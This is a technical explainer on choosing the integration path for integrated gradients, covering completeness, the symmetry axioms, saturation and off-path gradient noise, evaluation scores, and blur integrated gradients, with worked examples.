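# Choosing the integration path for integrated gradients

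## Integrated gradients and why the path is a free choice

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining one output of a neural network. It gives each input feature a number, called its attribution, for how much that feature contributed to the output. In an image, each pixel is a feature, and the attributions together make a heatmap. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on networks for object recognition, eye disease, text and chemistry. A typical use is debugging, for instance checking whether a network that grades retinal photographs responds to the lesions in them.

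IG starts from a baseline, an input meant to carry no information (for images, usually a black one), and adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input. That line is one of infinitely many possible integration paths. The resulting attribution maps often look noisy, partly because of the inputs that lie along the line, and researchers have proposed many other paths since 2020. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists, among others, paths that sharpen a blurred image step by step, paths that move the least sensitive pixels first, and paths that stay among the images a generative model can produce.

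### From the gradient to the path integral

An image classifier takes in a list of pixel intensities and returns one score for each class, such as dog, cat or goldfish. A final softmax step usually turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people read as the model's confidence in each class. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) attributes one of these numbers at a time, so F(x) below is a single number, such as the confidence in "dog" for the image x.

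The gradient of F is the list of its partial derivatives. The entry ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which F changes when pixel i changes slightly and the other pixels stay fixed. For a linear model such as F = 3x + 2y, the gradient is (3, 2) everywhere, and multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value gives exactly what that feature added to F. In a deep network, the gradient varies with the input, so its value at one input describes F only near that input.

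The function can be flat in that neighbourhood. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At the input x = 2 the gradient is zero, which would suggest that x is irrelevant, although f is 0 at x = 0. The same problem occurs with confident classifiers, because a score already close to 1 hardly responds to small changes in the input.

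IG avoids this by averaging the slope over the inputs between the baseline and the actual input. On the path from the baseline x = 0 to x = 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in f.

With many features the walk can take many routes. Let α run from 0 to 1 and let x(α) be the point reached at α, with the baseline x′ at α = 0 and the input x at α = 1. The attribution of feature i along this path is

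Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ) · (dxᵢ/dα) dα,

with the gradient taken at x(α). Each small step multiplies the pixel's gradient by the distance that the pixel moves in that step, and the integral adds up the products. A pixel that stands still during some stretch of the path therefore collects nothing there, however steep its gradient. Several of the alternative paths exploit this.

On the straight line every pixel moves at a constant speed: xᵢ(α) = x′ᵢ + α(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). The speed comes out of the integral, and what remains is the formula for IG:

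IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα.

Practitioners approximate the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

The factor in front makes the choice of baseline important. A pixel with the same value in the baseline and the input gets exactly zero attribution, so a black baseline gives black pixels none. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a photograph of a black beetle, where IG highlights the bright background but not the middle of the insect. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and shows a complete absence of signal. The second condition is needed because an adversarially altered picture can also score near zero, and the attributions would then reflect its peculiarities.

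### One total, many ways to split it

The function F(x, y) = xy is about the simplest example in which the path matters. It is zero unless both features are present, and it rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1). Its partial derivatives are ∂F/∂x = y and ∂F/∂y = x.

On the straight line, x = y = α, so the attribution of x is the integral of α from 0 to 1, which is 1/2, and y gets the same. If x moves first and y afterwards, y is still 0 while x moves, so the gradient for x is zero and x gets an attribution of 0. Then y moves with x already at 1, so the gradient for y is 1 and y gets the full attribution of 1.

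| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Attribution of x | Attribution of y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x first, then y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y first, then x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Along the curve y = x² | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| y up to 2, x across to 1, y back down to 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show the attributions in this example as areas. For a path inside the unit square, the area under the path is the attribution of x and the area above it is the attribution of y. Bending the path moves area from one attribution to the other, but their total stays the same. The path in the last row of the table, however, leaves the square, and y has to turn back. A path on which no feature turns back is monotone, and for this function only a non-monotone path can produce a negative attribution.

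The constant total is no accident of the example. By the chain rule, F changes along any path at the rate dF/dα = Σᵢ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dα). Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes F(x) − F(x′), and the right side becomes the sum of the attributions:

Σᵢ Aᵢ = F(x) − F(x′).

This property is called completeness. Its derivation depends on the endpoints of the path but not on its shape. It also requires F to be smooth enough, and the 2017 paper's condition, that F is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, is slightly too weak. Lerma and Lucas give the example of max(x, y), which has no partial derivatives at any point of the line x = y. The straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies on that line. Their corrected version requires F to have bounded steepness and to be differentiable at almost every point of the path.

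Completeness is a useful check on the arithmetic, since attributions that fail to add up mean too few steps, but it is a very weak guide to the individual attributions. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2024) describes the problem as underdetermined, because there is one equation but a separate unknown for each feature. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and completeness fixes only the sum of their attributions.

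### How strong is the case for the straight line?

Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the simplest path to write down. It also preserves symmetry for every function. If swapping two features never changes F, and the features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input, they get equal attributions, as x and y do in the first row of the table.

The 2017 paper also stated that no other path method preserves symmetry, which is wrong as worded. Lerma and Lucas built paths that are straight whenever two features have the same start value and the same end value, and curved otherwise. These paths satisfy the definition of symmetry preservation. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line because of it.

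Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the result by adding a second requirement, affine scale invariance, which means that a change of units (such as Fahrenheit to Celsius) must not change the attributions. Changing units can turn any baseline into all zeros and any input that differs from it in every feature into all ones, so the path must have the same shape for every such pair. Between all zeros and all ones, every feature goes from 0 to 1, so symmetry requires the features to stay equal along the whole path. The straight line is the only single monotone path that meets this condition.

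The restriction to a single path matters because, as Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) pointed out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, if some path methods satisfy the basic axioms, averages of them do too. The best-known average is the Shapley value, which switches features one at a time from baseline to input and averages over all possible orders. For xy, it agrees with the straight line at 1/2 each. For x¹⁰⁰y between (0, 0) and (2, 2), it still gives half to each, while IG gives 100/101 of the total to x. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the equal split naive. For min(x, y) between (0, 0) and (1, 3), x is always the smaller of the two on the straight line, so IG attributes the whole total to x, while the Shapley value again gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues write of this case that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

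For images, the symmetry argument is weaker still. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, object that it ignores where the two pixels lie and seems to make sense only for inputs without any geometry. A photo classifier is unlikely to give the same output for every image when two given pixels are swapped, so the condition will seldom apply. (Sundararajan also co-wrote the original integrated gradients paper.) Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, add that people compute attributions for one particular network, and other paths may also be symmetric for that network.

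So the axioms support the straight line as a sensible default but do not rule out other paths. Completeness does not rule them out either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) classifies the variants of IG by whether they change the baseline, the path or both, and finds that all of them satisfy completeness. They differ in where along the path they accumulate attribution. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) measured this over 100 images and found that IG, Guided IG and Blur IG accumulate most of their absolute attribution early, while the path is still far from the input, whereas the Reveal-IG variants accumulate most of it late.

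### The scores

Since the axioms leave the choice open, people compare paths by scoring the maps they produce. Four scores come up again and again.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined the deletion and insertion scores. To compute the deletion score, one ranks the pixels by attribution, sets them to zero in batches from the highest rank down, and records the model's confidence after each batch. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the fraction of pixels removed, and lower is better. For example, if a goldfish picture consists of four equal patches, confidence might start at 0.9 and fall to 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0 as the patches are removed. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.19. If the ranking had put the decisive patch last, the confidences might have been 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, for an area of 0.71.

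Insertion instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, and a higher area under the confidence curve is better. If confidence in the goldfish goes 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, the area is about 0.73. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blur because pasting pixels onto a plain canvas can create spurious evidence. For example, the classifier may label an oval patch on grey as a balloon. They kept the constant fill for deletion because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings.

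The softmax information curve (SIC) comes from the XRAI paper and resembles insertion, with a different horizontal axis. Kapishnikov and colleagues restore the top-ranked regions of a blurred image and plot the compressed file size of the partly restored image, relative to the original, on the horizontal axis. The vertical axis shows the model's confidence as a share of its original confidence. If the file reaches 20% of its full size and confidence reaches 0.72 out of an original 0.9, the curve passes through (0.2, 0.8). They preferred file size to pixel count because a few pixels along an edge can carry more information than a large smooth patch, and because counting area would penalise connected regions. Higher scores are better, but even a random ranking scored 0.445 on one standard network (ResNet50), where IG with a black baseline scored 0.515 and XRAI, which pools IG attributions over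 image regions, scored 0.749.

Localization requires human annotators to mark the object, and the score measures how well high attributions coincide with the marked region. Kapishnikov and colleagues evaluate Guided IG this way, treating each pixel's attribution as a prediction of whether the pixel belongs to the object and computing the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly picked object pixel has a higher attribution than a randomly picked background pixel, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two object pixels have attributions of 5 and 2 and two background pixels have 3 and 1, the object pixel ranks higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUC is 0.75.

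### Faithful maps and clean maps

Insertion, deletion and SIC measure the model's output on altered images, whereas localization compares the attribution map with a human drawing. Wang and colleagues distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's decision depends on, from explainability, which they use to mean whether people can make sense of the explanation. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of 13 attribution methods on eight networks and a fixed set of 1,000 images, likewise scores faithfulness and localization separately.

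In many photographs the distinction makes no practical difference, because the classifier does rely on the object. This is probably why SIC and localization gave similar rankings in the 2019 XRAI experiments, and why the XRAI paper suggested using SIC when no masks are available. But classifiers also use context. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the road helped the model predict "car", a map that highlights the road is correct, but a localization score counts it as an error. A method can also localize fairly well without using the model at all. In the Guided IG experiments, a plain edge detector reached an AUC of 0.611 on ImageNet photographs with the MobileNet network, against 0.629 for IG.

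The model-based scores have their own problems, chiefly that half-erased images are unlike anything in the network's training data. But they do test the model itself, which matters when judging a new path. For example, a classifier might recognise cows largely by the grass they stand on. Its straight-line map is speckled and puts much of the attribution on the meadow, while the map from a new path shows a crisp cow on a dark background. Both maps satisfy completeness, and the new one has a higher localization score and is far easier to read, but it describes the classifier less accurately because it gives the grass too little attribution.

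## How a straight path collects noise

Much of the noise in a straight-line map comes from two properties of deep networks, saturation and curvature. Because of saturation, the output often reaches its final level early on the path, but IG keeps adding gradients until the end. Because of curvature, the output can change steeply in directions that the path does not take, so the gradient at a point on the path may be mostly perpendicular to the path. A function of two features is enough to show both effects.

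### A small ripple with a large attribution

Suppose F(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + 0.01 sin(100(x − y)), with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 1). The first term weights the two features equally, and the second is a ripple that adds or subtracts at most 0.01. Raising either feature from 0 to 1 increases F by between 0.48 and 0.52, whatever the value of the other, so we would expect attributions of about 1/2 each.

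The partial derivatives are

∂F/∂x = 1/2 + cos(100(x − y)),

∂F/∂y = 1/2 − cos(100(x − y)).

Differentiating the sine term multiplies its 0.01 coefficient by 100, so a negligible ripple has a steep slope. On the straight line, x equals y, so the cosine in the gradient is 1 and the gradient is (1.5, −0.5) at every point. Each feature changes by 1 along the path, so IG attributes 1.5 to x and −0.5 to y, as if y had lowered the output.

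The gradient splits into two parts, (1.5, −0.5) = (0.5, 0.5) + (1, −1). The first part points along the path and accounts for the whole rise of F from 0 to 1. The second part, the off-path gradient, is perpendicular to the path, so it does not change the output there, and the ripple is zero everywhere on the diagonal. But IG multiplies each feature's gradient by that feature's step, so over the whole path the off-path gradient adds 1 to x's attribution and subtracts 1 from y's.

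A finer ripple does more damage. With an amplitude of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000, the attributions are 10.5 and −9.5, although the ripple now changes the output by at most 0.001. There is no limit to this. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives the general theorem: a function on a surface can be extended to the surrounding space with any derivatives one likes across the surface. A path is a one-dimensional case, so the outputs along it do not restrict the off-path gradient at all. (The adaptive path of Guided IG moves slightly off the diagonal here and gets roughly 1/2 for each feature.)

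### Curvature in trained networks

Trained image classifiers have something like these ripples. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) took pairs of photographs and altered one in each pair, too slightly for people to notice, until its explanation resembled the other's. A photograph of a dog could get the explanation of a photograph of a cat. They tested six explanation methods, including IG, on the VGG-16 network, using 100 images for each method. The predicted class never changed, and the output vector typically changed by about 0.001.

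They explain geometrically why this works. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If a tiny move along the surface turns the gradient sharply, the surface must be strongly curved. The ripple function has the same property. The points (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5157, 0.4843) both have an output of 0.5, but the gradient is (1.5, −0.5) at one and (−0.5, 1.5) at the other.

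Dombrowski and colleagues also proved a bound for networks that use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Between two nearby points on the surface, the gradient's direction changes by at most βC times the distance between them along the surface. C depends on the network's weights, and a larger β makes softplus follow the kink in ReLU more closely. As softplus approaches ReLU, β grows without limit and the bound no longer restricts the gradient's direction. The evidence that gradients do turn this sharply comes from the manipulated photographs, because an upper bound only limits how sharply they can turn.

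The theorem is about inputs with equal outputs, but Kapishnikov and colleagues looked at neighbours with very different outputs. They found two images close to a point on the straight path, one with a very low score for the class and the other with a very high one. The slope between such images must be steep. If they are 0.1 apart and their scores differ by 0.9, the average slope between them is 9. Where the score hardly changes along the path, a slope that steep has to run mostly across it. They illustrate this with a single photograph, which shows that it can happen but not how often.

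### What saturation adds

We can give the example a plateau by replacing (x + y)/2 with min(5(x + y)/2, 1). On the diagonal, this term climbs from 0 to 1 by α = 0.2 and then stays at 1. Its slope in each feature is 2.5 before the plateau and 0 on it. The ripple is unchanged, so it still adds to x and subtracts from y at a constant rate of 1.

| Stretch of the path | x, main term | y, main term | x, ripple | y, ripple | Change in output |
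|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α from 0 to 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| α from 0.2 to 1 (plateau) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Whole path | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The attributions are again 1.5 and −0.5, but 80% of the ripple's contribution now comes from the plateau, where the output does not change. Stopping at α = 0.2 would give 0.7 and 0.3, much closer to an even split, though the ripple still distorts it.

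A plateau is harmful only when it is flat along the path and steep across it. Without the ripple, the gradient on the plateau is zero in every direction and IG adds nothing there. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives the extreme case of a path that lies entirely in the inactive region of a ReLU, where every gradient is zero and so IG is zero for all features. Curvature produces the gradient across the path, and saturation lets it accumulate over a long stretch that contributes little signal.

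Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured how much plateaus matter in practice in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020). They used 2,500 ImageNet photographs, three standard networks, a baseline of zeros and 200 integration steps. For each image, they found the first point α* at which the output had made 90% of its total change, and split the integral there into a left part covering the climb and a right part covering the plateau. By completeness, the attributions in the right part sum to only 10% of the change. Individual attributions there can still be large, because positive and negative ones can cancel in the sum.

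| Network | Average α* | Size of right part relative to left (L2 norm) | Cosine similarity, left and full map | Cosine similarity, right and full map | Faithfulness: left / full / right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.284 / 0.249 / 0.157 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.171 / 0.146 / 0.088 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.142 / 0.128 / 0.081 |

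On Inception-v3, the last tenth of the change in output came with about two and a half times as much attribution as the first nine tenths. Even with the cut at 99%, more attribution came after the cut than before it on Inception-v3 (1.57 times as much) and ResNet-50 (1.05 times), though not on VGG-19 (0.76 times). The gradient is largest during the climb, but it stays well above zero on the long plateau that follows. The climb and the plateau also produced different maps, with a cosine similarity of only 0.26 on Inception-v3 (1 would mean the same pattern). On all three networks, the full map resembled the plateau map more than the climb map.

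The faithfulness column gives the area between two deletion curves, one with the top-ranked pixels removed first and one with the bottom-ranked pixels removed first. Higher is better. The climb alone scored about 10% to 17% higher than the full map, a modest gain for discarding most of the attribution. The plateau part still scored above zero, so its ranking had some value. Miglani and colleagues deleted pixels by setting them to zero, the baseline their paths started from, so the test was not independent of the method. When they added small random changes to the image, the climb's map also changed less than the full map. On Inception-v3, it changed by 0.53 of its own size, compared with 0.57 for the full map.

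These numbers are for logits, the scores before the final softmax. Softmax multiplies the gradient of the class's own logit by S(1 − S), where S is the confidence. This factor is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so gradients on a very confident plateau contribute less noise. A plateau at 0.6 gets almost none of this reduction, because the factor is still 0.24.

Later papers mostly start from the 2020 result. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) shows an image for which the gradient at α = 0.02 alone gives an excellent-looking map, which motivates reweighting the saturated part of the path. In *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, Henry, Ruget and colleagues saw the plateau with both logits and softmax outputs. They also tested whether plateau gradients are worthless, using one image and their own path instead of the straight line. Revealing pixels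 in the order given by the plateau gradients scored 0.69 on the softmax information curve, compared with 0.92 for gradients from the sensitive stretch and 0.42 for a random order. One image is weak evidence, but the result agrees with the plateau's positive faithfulness scores in the earlier experiment.

The plateau is not always the main source of noise. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that in language models the largest gradients occur near the baseline, where the input is almost an empty sentence and unlike anything in the training data, and that these gradients dominate the integral. For images, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* also finds problems early on the path, because the straight line introduces fine detail at the same rate as large shapes. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* finds that IG collects most of its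 absolute attribution early. This can be consistent with the results of Miglani and colleagues, because if the plateau starts at α = 0.28, much of what IG collects in the first half of the path comes from the plateau.

### Why the errors do not cancel

Off-path gradients average out only if their direction varies from step to step. Suppose each of 200 steps adds an error of size 1/200 to some pixel. The total error is typically about 0.07 if the signs are random, but 1 if they are all the same.

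Kapishnikov and colleagues measured both the size and the direction of the gradients. For one photograph with a black baseline, the slope of the output along the path was close to zero from α = 0.3 to α = 1, while the norm of the full gradient stayed high, by their estimate an order of magnitude larger. For a photograph of a house finch, they computed the cosine similarity between the gradients at α = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and those at all other steps. The gradients were correlated along the path, so pixels irrelevant to the prediction kept collecting attribution of the same sign. They published both measurements as plots for individual images, which don't show how strong the correlation is in general.

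Whether the noise is independent from one point of the path to the next matters a good deal for proposed remedies. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) assumes that it is, and models the gradient as a smooth signal plus independent noise. Under that assumption, weighting each gradient by α cuts the variance of an attribution to a third. The paper's simulations confirm the factor, but they add independent noise to three simple functions, so they don't test the assumption. The ripple function is the opposite case, because its off-path gradient is (1, −1) at every step. Weighting by α turns its attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 into 0.75 and −0.25, which halves both but leaves their ratio unchanged.

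### Why completeness and more steps do not help

At each step, the off-path contributions sum to zero across the features because the off-path gradient is perpendicular to the step. Checking the total for completeness therefore doesn't reveal them. In the ripple example, the attributions sum to 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is the change in output, and the sum would equal that change for a ripple of any steepness.

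*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the completeness error of a finite sum equals the error in approximating the integral of the output's slope along the path. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) points out that this completeness error is only a lower bound on the true error, since an overestimate for one pixel can offset an underestimate for another.

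More steps shrink the gap. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) found that it levelled off at around 500 steps for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral language models. Qwen needed more, and the experiments used 1,000 for it. Some networks need far fewer. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based models of the Earth system, recovered 99.42% of a change in predicted temperature with four steps. It also tests the correlation between the attributions from m steps and those from 2m steps.

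The ripple function passes both tests with a single step. Its gradient is constant along the diagonal, so one step gives exactly 1.5 and −0.5, and more steps give the same result. More steps bring the sum closer to the integral, but here the integral itself contains the off-path gradient. Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, split each step of the path into a part along the gradient, which changes the output, and a part perpendicular to it, which does not change the output but still moves attribution between pixels. They also treat this as a separate problem from numerical error.

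### Is the noise in the map or in the model?

So far "noise" has meant attribution that the output does not seem to justify, but every gradient in the sum is a correct derivative of the model. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) considered two explanations for speckled gradient maps. The scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, or the derivatives might fluctuate in ways that mean very little. To support the second explanation, they followed the derivatives for one pixel between two images that people cannot tell apart. The values swung widely, although the network classified every image in between correctly. To reduce the noise, they average the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the image. Among 200 randomly chosen images, they found the averaged maps consistently more coherent than those of IG, but they judged this by eye, without ground truth.

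Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue for the first explanation, that gradients are grainy because the network relies on fine detail. They trained networks that differed only in the sharpness of the ReLU kink, using Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet at two resolutions, with ten random seeds each. Sharper kinks produced finer-grained gradient maps. On this view, a method that smooths the map afterwards explains a smoother substitute for the network, and they call the resulting difference the explanation gap.

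This is good evidence that the grain comes from the network and not from the plotting or the arithmetic. But it concerns the raw gradient at the input, and a network's output can slope steeply in a direction without depending much on it. In the ripple example, averaging the attributions over many parallel lines, shifted sideways by up to one full period of the ripple (about 0.063 in x − y), cancels the cosine and gives both features 1/2. These attributions do explain a substitute, (x + y)/2, rather than F, but the two never differ by more than 0.01. Smoothing loses more near the images that Kapishnikov and colleagues found, where almost identical inputs get very high and very low scores, because it hides this instability, which is an important fact about the classifier.

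Telling these cases apart requires evaluating the function at points off the straight line. For example, F₂(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + 0.5 sin(2(x − y)) has a broad wave where F has a fine ripple. On the diagonal, F₂ has the same values as F and the same gradient, (1.5, −0.5), so IG returns the same attributions. But for F₂ these lopsided attributions are roughly right, because switching on x alone raises the output to 0.95, while switching on y alone raises it only to 0.05. For F, either feature alone raises the output to about 0.5.

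## Blur integrated gradients

The path in blur integrated gradients (Blur IG) starts from a heavily blurred copy of the input and sharpens it step by step, so large shapes appear first and fine texture last. On the straight-line path, both appear at the same rate. The Blur IG path runs through the image's scale space, the computer vision term for the family of increasingly blurred versions of an image.

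Xu and colleagues chose this path because, they argue, blurring removes features from an image without adding new ones. Attribution methods compare the real input with altered versions of it. If an alteration removes a feature and the score falls, that feature probably mattered. But if an alteration adds a feature, the score may change because of the addition, and the attribution map can then highlight features that the image does not contain.

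### The path and its integral

Let z(x, y) be the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y, and let α now stand for the amount of blur. (On the straight line, α was the fraction of the path already covered.) The blurred image L is a weighted average of z, with weights from a Gaussian bell curve:

L(x, y, α) = Σₘ Σₙ (1/(πα)) · exp(−(m² + n²)/α) · z(x − m, y − n).

The weight depends on m² + n², the squared distance to the neighbouring pixel. The published formula has a misprint, x² + y², in the exponent, and *Strengthening Interpretability* (Singhi and Kumari, 2024) repeats it. The misprinted formula would give every pixel the summed brightness of the whole image, times a factor that depends only on the pixel's position. With the correct exponent, the blur has a standard deviation of σ = √(α/2) pixels.

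The attribution is the usual path integral, with blur as the quantity that changes:

BlurIG(x, y) = ∫ (∂F/∂L) · (∂L/∂α) dα, with α running from ∞ down to 0.

In practice, the integral becomes a sum that starts at some maximum blur. (The published sum lacks the minus sign that a decreasing α requires, so code that followed it literally would reverse the sign of every attribution.)

Gaussian blurring spreads brightness the way heat spreads through a metal plate, and L obeys the diffusion equation

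∂L/∂α = ¼ ∇²L.

The Laplacian ∇²L is the sum of the second derivatives of L in x and y. It is positive where a pixel is darker than its immediate surroundings and negative where the pixel is brighter. Blurring therefore moves each pixel's value closer to those around it, and sharpening moves it further away.

Blurring and differentiating give the same result in either order, so ∇²L equals (∇²G) * z, where G is the Gaussian kernel and * stands for convolution. The integral becomes

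BlurIG(x, y) = ¼ ∫ (∂F/∂L) · ((∇²G) * z) dα, with the same limits.

The filter ∇²G, the Laplacian of Gaussian, is a standard edge detector that picks out detail of roughly one size at a time. In each step, the gradient shows where the network is sensitive, and the filter shows the coarseness of the detail entering the image there. In Xu and colleagues' example, a photograph of a jackfruit, the attributions fall on the stem and the overall shape at high blur and on the spiky skin at low blur.

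### A striped image

The diffusion equation is easy to solve for stripes, cos(ωx). Their Laplacian is −ω² cos(ωx), so the stripes keep their shape while their contrast fades as exp(−ω²α/4). The contrast halves at α = 4 ln 2/ω². For stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, ω = 2π/4 ≈ 1.57 and the contrast halves at α ≈ 1.1.

| Period of the stripes | ω | α at half contrast | σ at half contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
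| 4 pixels | 1.57 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 8 pixels | 0.79 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 16 pixels | 0.39 | 18 | 3 |
| 32 pixels | 0.20 | 72 | 6 |

Doubling the period of the stripes quadruples the α at which they are still visible. As the path goes from blurred to sharp, the 32-pixel stripes are half restored at α ≈ 72, when the 4-pixel stripes are still invisible. Attribution for a network that relies on the coarse stripes therefore accumulates around that point, while a network that relies on the fine stripes gets almost none until the very end of the path.

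The spacing of the steps therefore matters. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* compared path methods and ran Blur IG with 200 steps and a maximum σ of 35, or a maximum α of 2,450. If the steps are even in α, as in the published formula, each covers about 12 units of α, and the 8-pixel stripes regain 85% of their contrast in the last step. If the steps are even in σ, the same change is spread over about 14 steps. Singhi and Kumari used the original code with its default settings and still found that the image barely changed until about the last 10% of the steps, when it sharpened noticeably.

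### Why Gaussian blur?

At a local maximum of brightness, such as the middle of a bright spot, the Laplacian is zero or negative, so by the diffusion equation more blur can only darken that pixel or leave it unchanged. Likewise, more blur can only brighten a local minimum or leave it unchanged. This is the causality axiom of scale-space theory. Xu and colleagues identify edges and textures with these maxima and minima and conclude that blurring can only destroy features.

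For images, the axiom guarantees that blurring does not enhance the extrema present at each level of blur. People often shorten this to "blurring creates no new extrema", but *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives* (2023) gives that stronger guarantee only for one-dimensional signals. Blurring an image can create a new peak. For example, if a narrow ridge climbs steadily from a low hill to a higher one, there is only one peak at first. Blurring lowers the narrow ridge faster than the broad hills, so the lower hill can become a second peak.

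Other kinds of blur do worse. A box blur, for example, replaces each pixel with the plain average over a window. As the window widens, a striped pattern fades, vanishes when the window is exactly one period wide, and then comes back with light and dark swapped. When the window is one and a half periods wide, the stripes have 21% of their original contrast. A path through these images would give the network images with stripes in places where the original has none.

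The Gaussian avoids this because exp(−ω²α/4) only falls towards zero. Xu and colleagues cite a 1990 theorem by Tony Lindeberg that the Gaussian is the only convolution kernel that satisfies four conditions. The kernel must treat the horizontal and vertical directions alike, change continuously with the amount of blur, and satisfy causality. Blurring by t₁ and then by t₂ must also equal blurring once by t₁ + t₂ (the semigroup property). The box blur also fails the semigroup condition, since two box blurs in a row make a triangular kernel, not a wider box.

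The argument needs a small correction on a pixel grid. *Approximation properties relative to continuous scale space for hybrid discretizations* (2024) explains that the discrete version of these conditions singles out a slightly different kernel, built from Bessel functions, and that the sampled Gaussian has problems at very fine scales. For example, at α = 0.1 the formula above gives a central weight of 1/(0.1π) ≈ 3.2 and other weights near zero, so the "blurred" image would be more than three times as bright as the original. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 fixes the brightness, and by α = 1 they sum to almost exactly 1 without rescaling.

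Blur IG is also limited to inputs with a geometry. Averaging neighbouring pixels makes sense because they share a unit, but averaging a patient's age with their blood pressure doesn't, and changing the unit of either would change the path. Blur IG therefore lacks the affine scale invariance that helped to single out the straight-line path, although this hardly matters for photographs.

### Black and random baselines by the same standard

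Xu and colleagues compare the paths on the one-dimensional signal x² + 1, which has a single minimum of 1 at x = 0. Blurring turns the signal into x² + 1 + α/2, so the minimum rises to 1 + α/2, as causality requires. Fading to black multiplies the signal by a factor below 1, so at half brightness the minimum falls to 0.5. This violates causality, though it creates no new extremum.

This violation seems mostly formal. At half brightness, the dip is darker because the whole signal is darker, but it stands out less, since the signal rises by only 0.5 between x = 0 and x = 1, compared with 1 in the original.

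Random baselines are a more serious problem because the path can create structure that the original image lacks. For example, if three neighbouring pixels have brightness 1, 2 and 3 and the noise baseline has values 3, 0 and 3, the pixels halfway along the straight line are 2, 1 and 3. The brightness dips in the middle instead of rising steadily. In one map of a starfish, random-baseline IG highlights spots outside the animal, which Xu and colleagues attribute to such accidental structure. Averaging over several random baselines reduces the problem but takes more computation.

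However, causality is a property of the images and doesn't determine how a network reacts to them. Blurring can add evidence for a class even as it removes detail. For example, a blurred lemon has no new peaks of brightness, but a classifier may mistake it for a ping-pong ball.

### Bridges, dogs and eggnog

Blur IG has the advantage of showing the scale at which a network recognises an object. In Inception-ResNet-v2, most of the attribution for "steel arch bridge" arose as σ fell from 6 to 3, and most of the attribution for "Maltese dog" as σ fell from 3 to 0. The bridge became recognisable roughly when detail as fine as stripes with a period of 16 to 32 pixels returned, and the dog only with finer detail. Dogs and bridges fill about the same share of the frame in ImageNet, so size alone does not explain the difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network needs fine detail to tell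 dog breeds apart.

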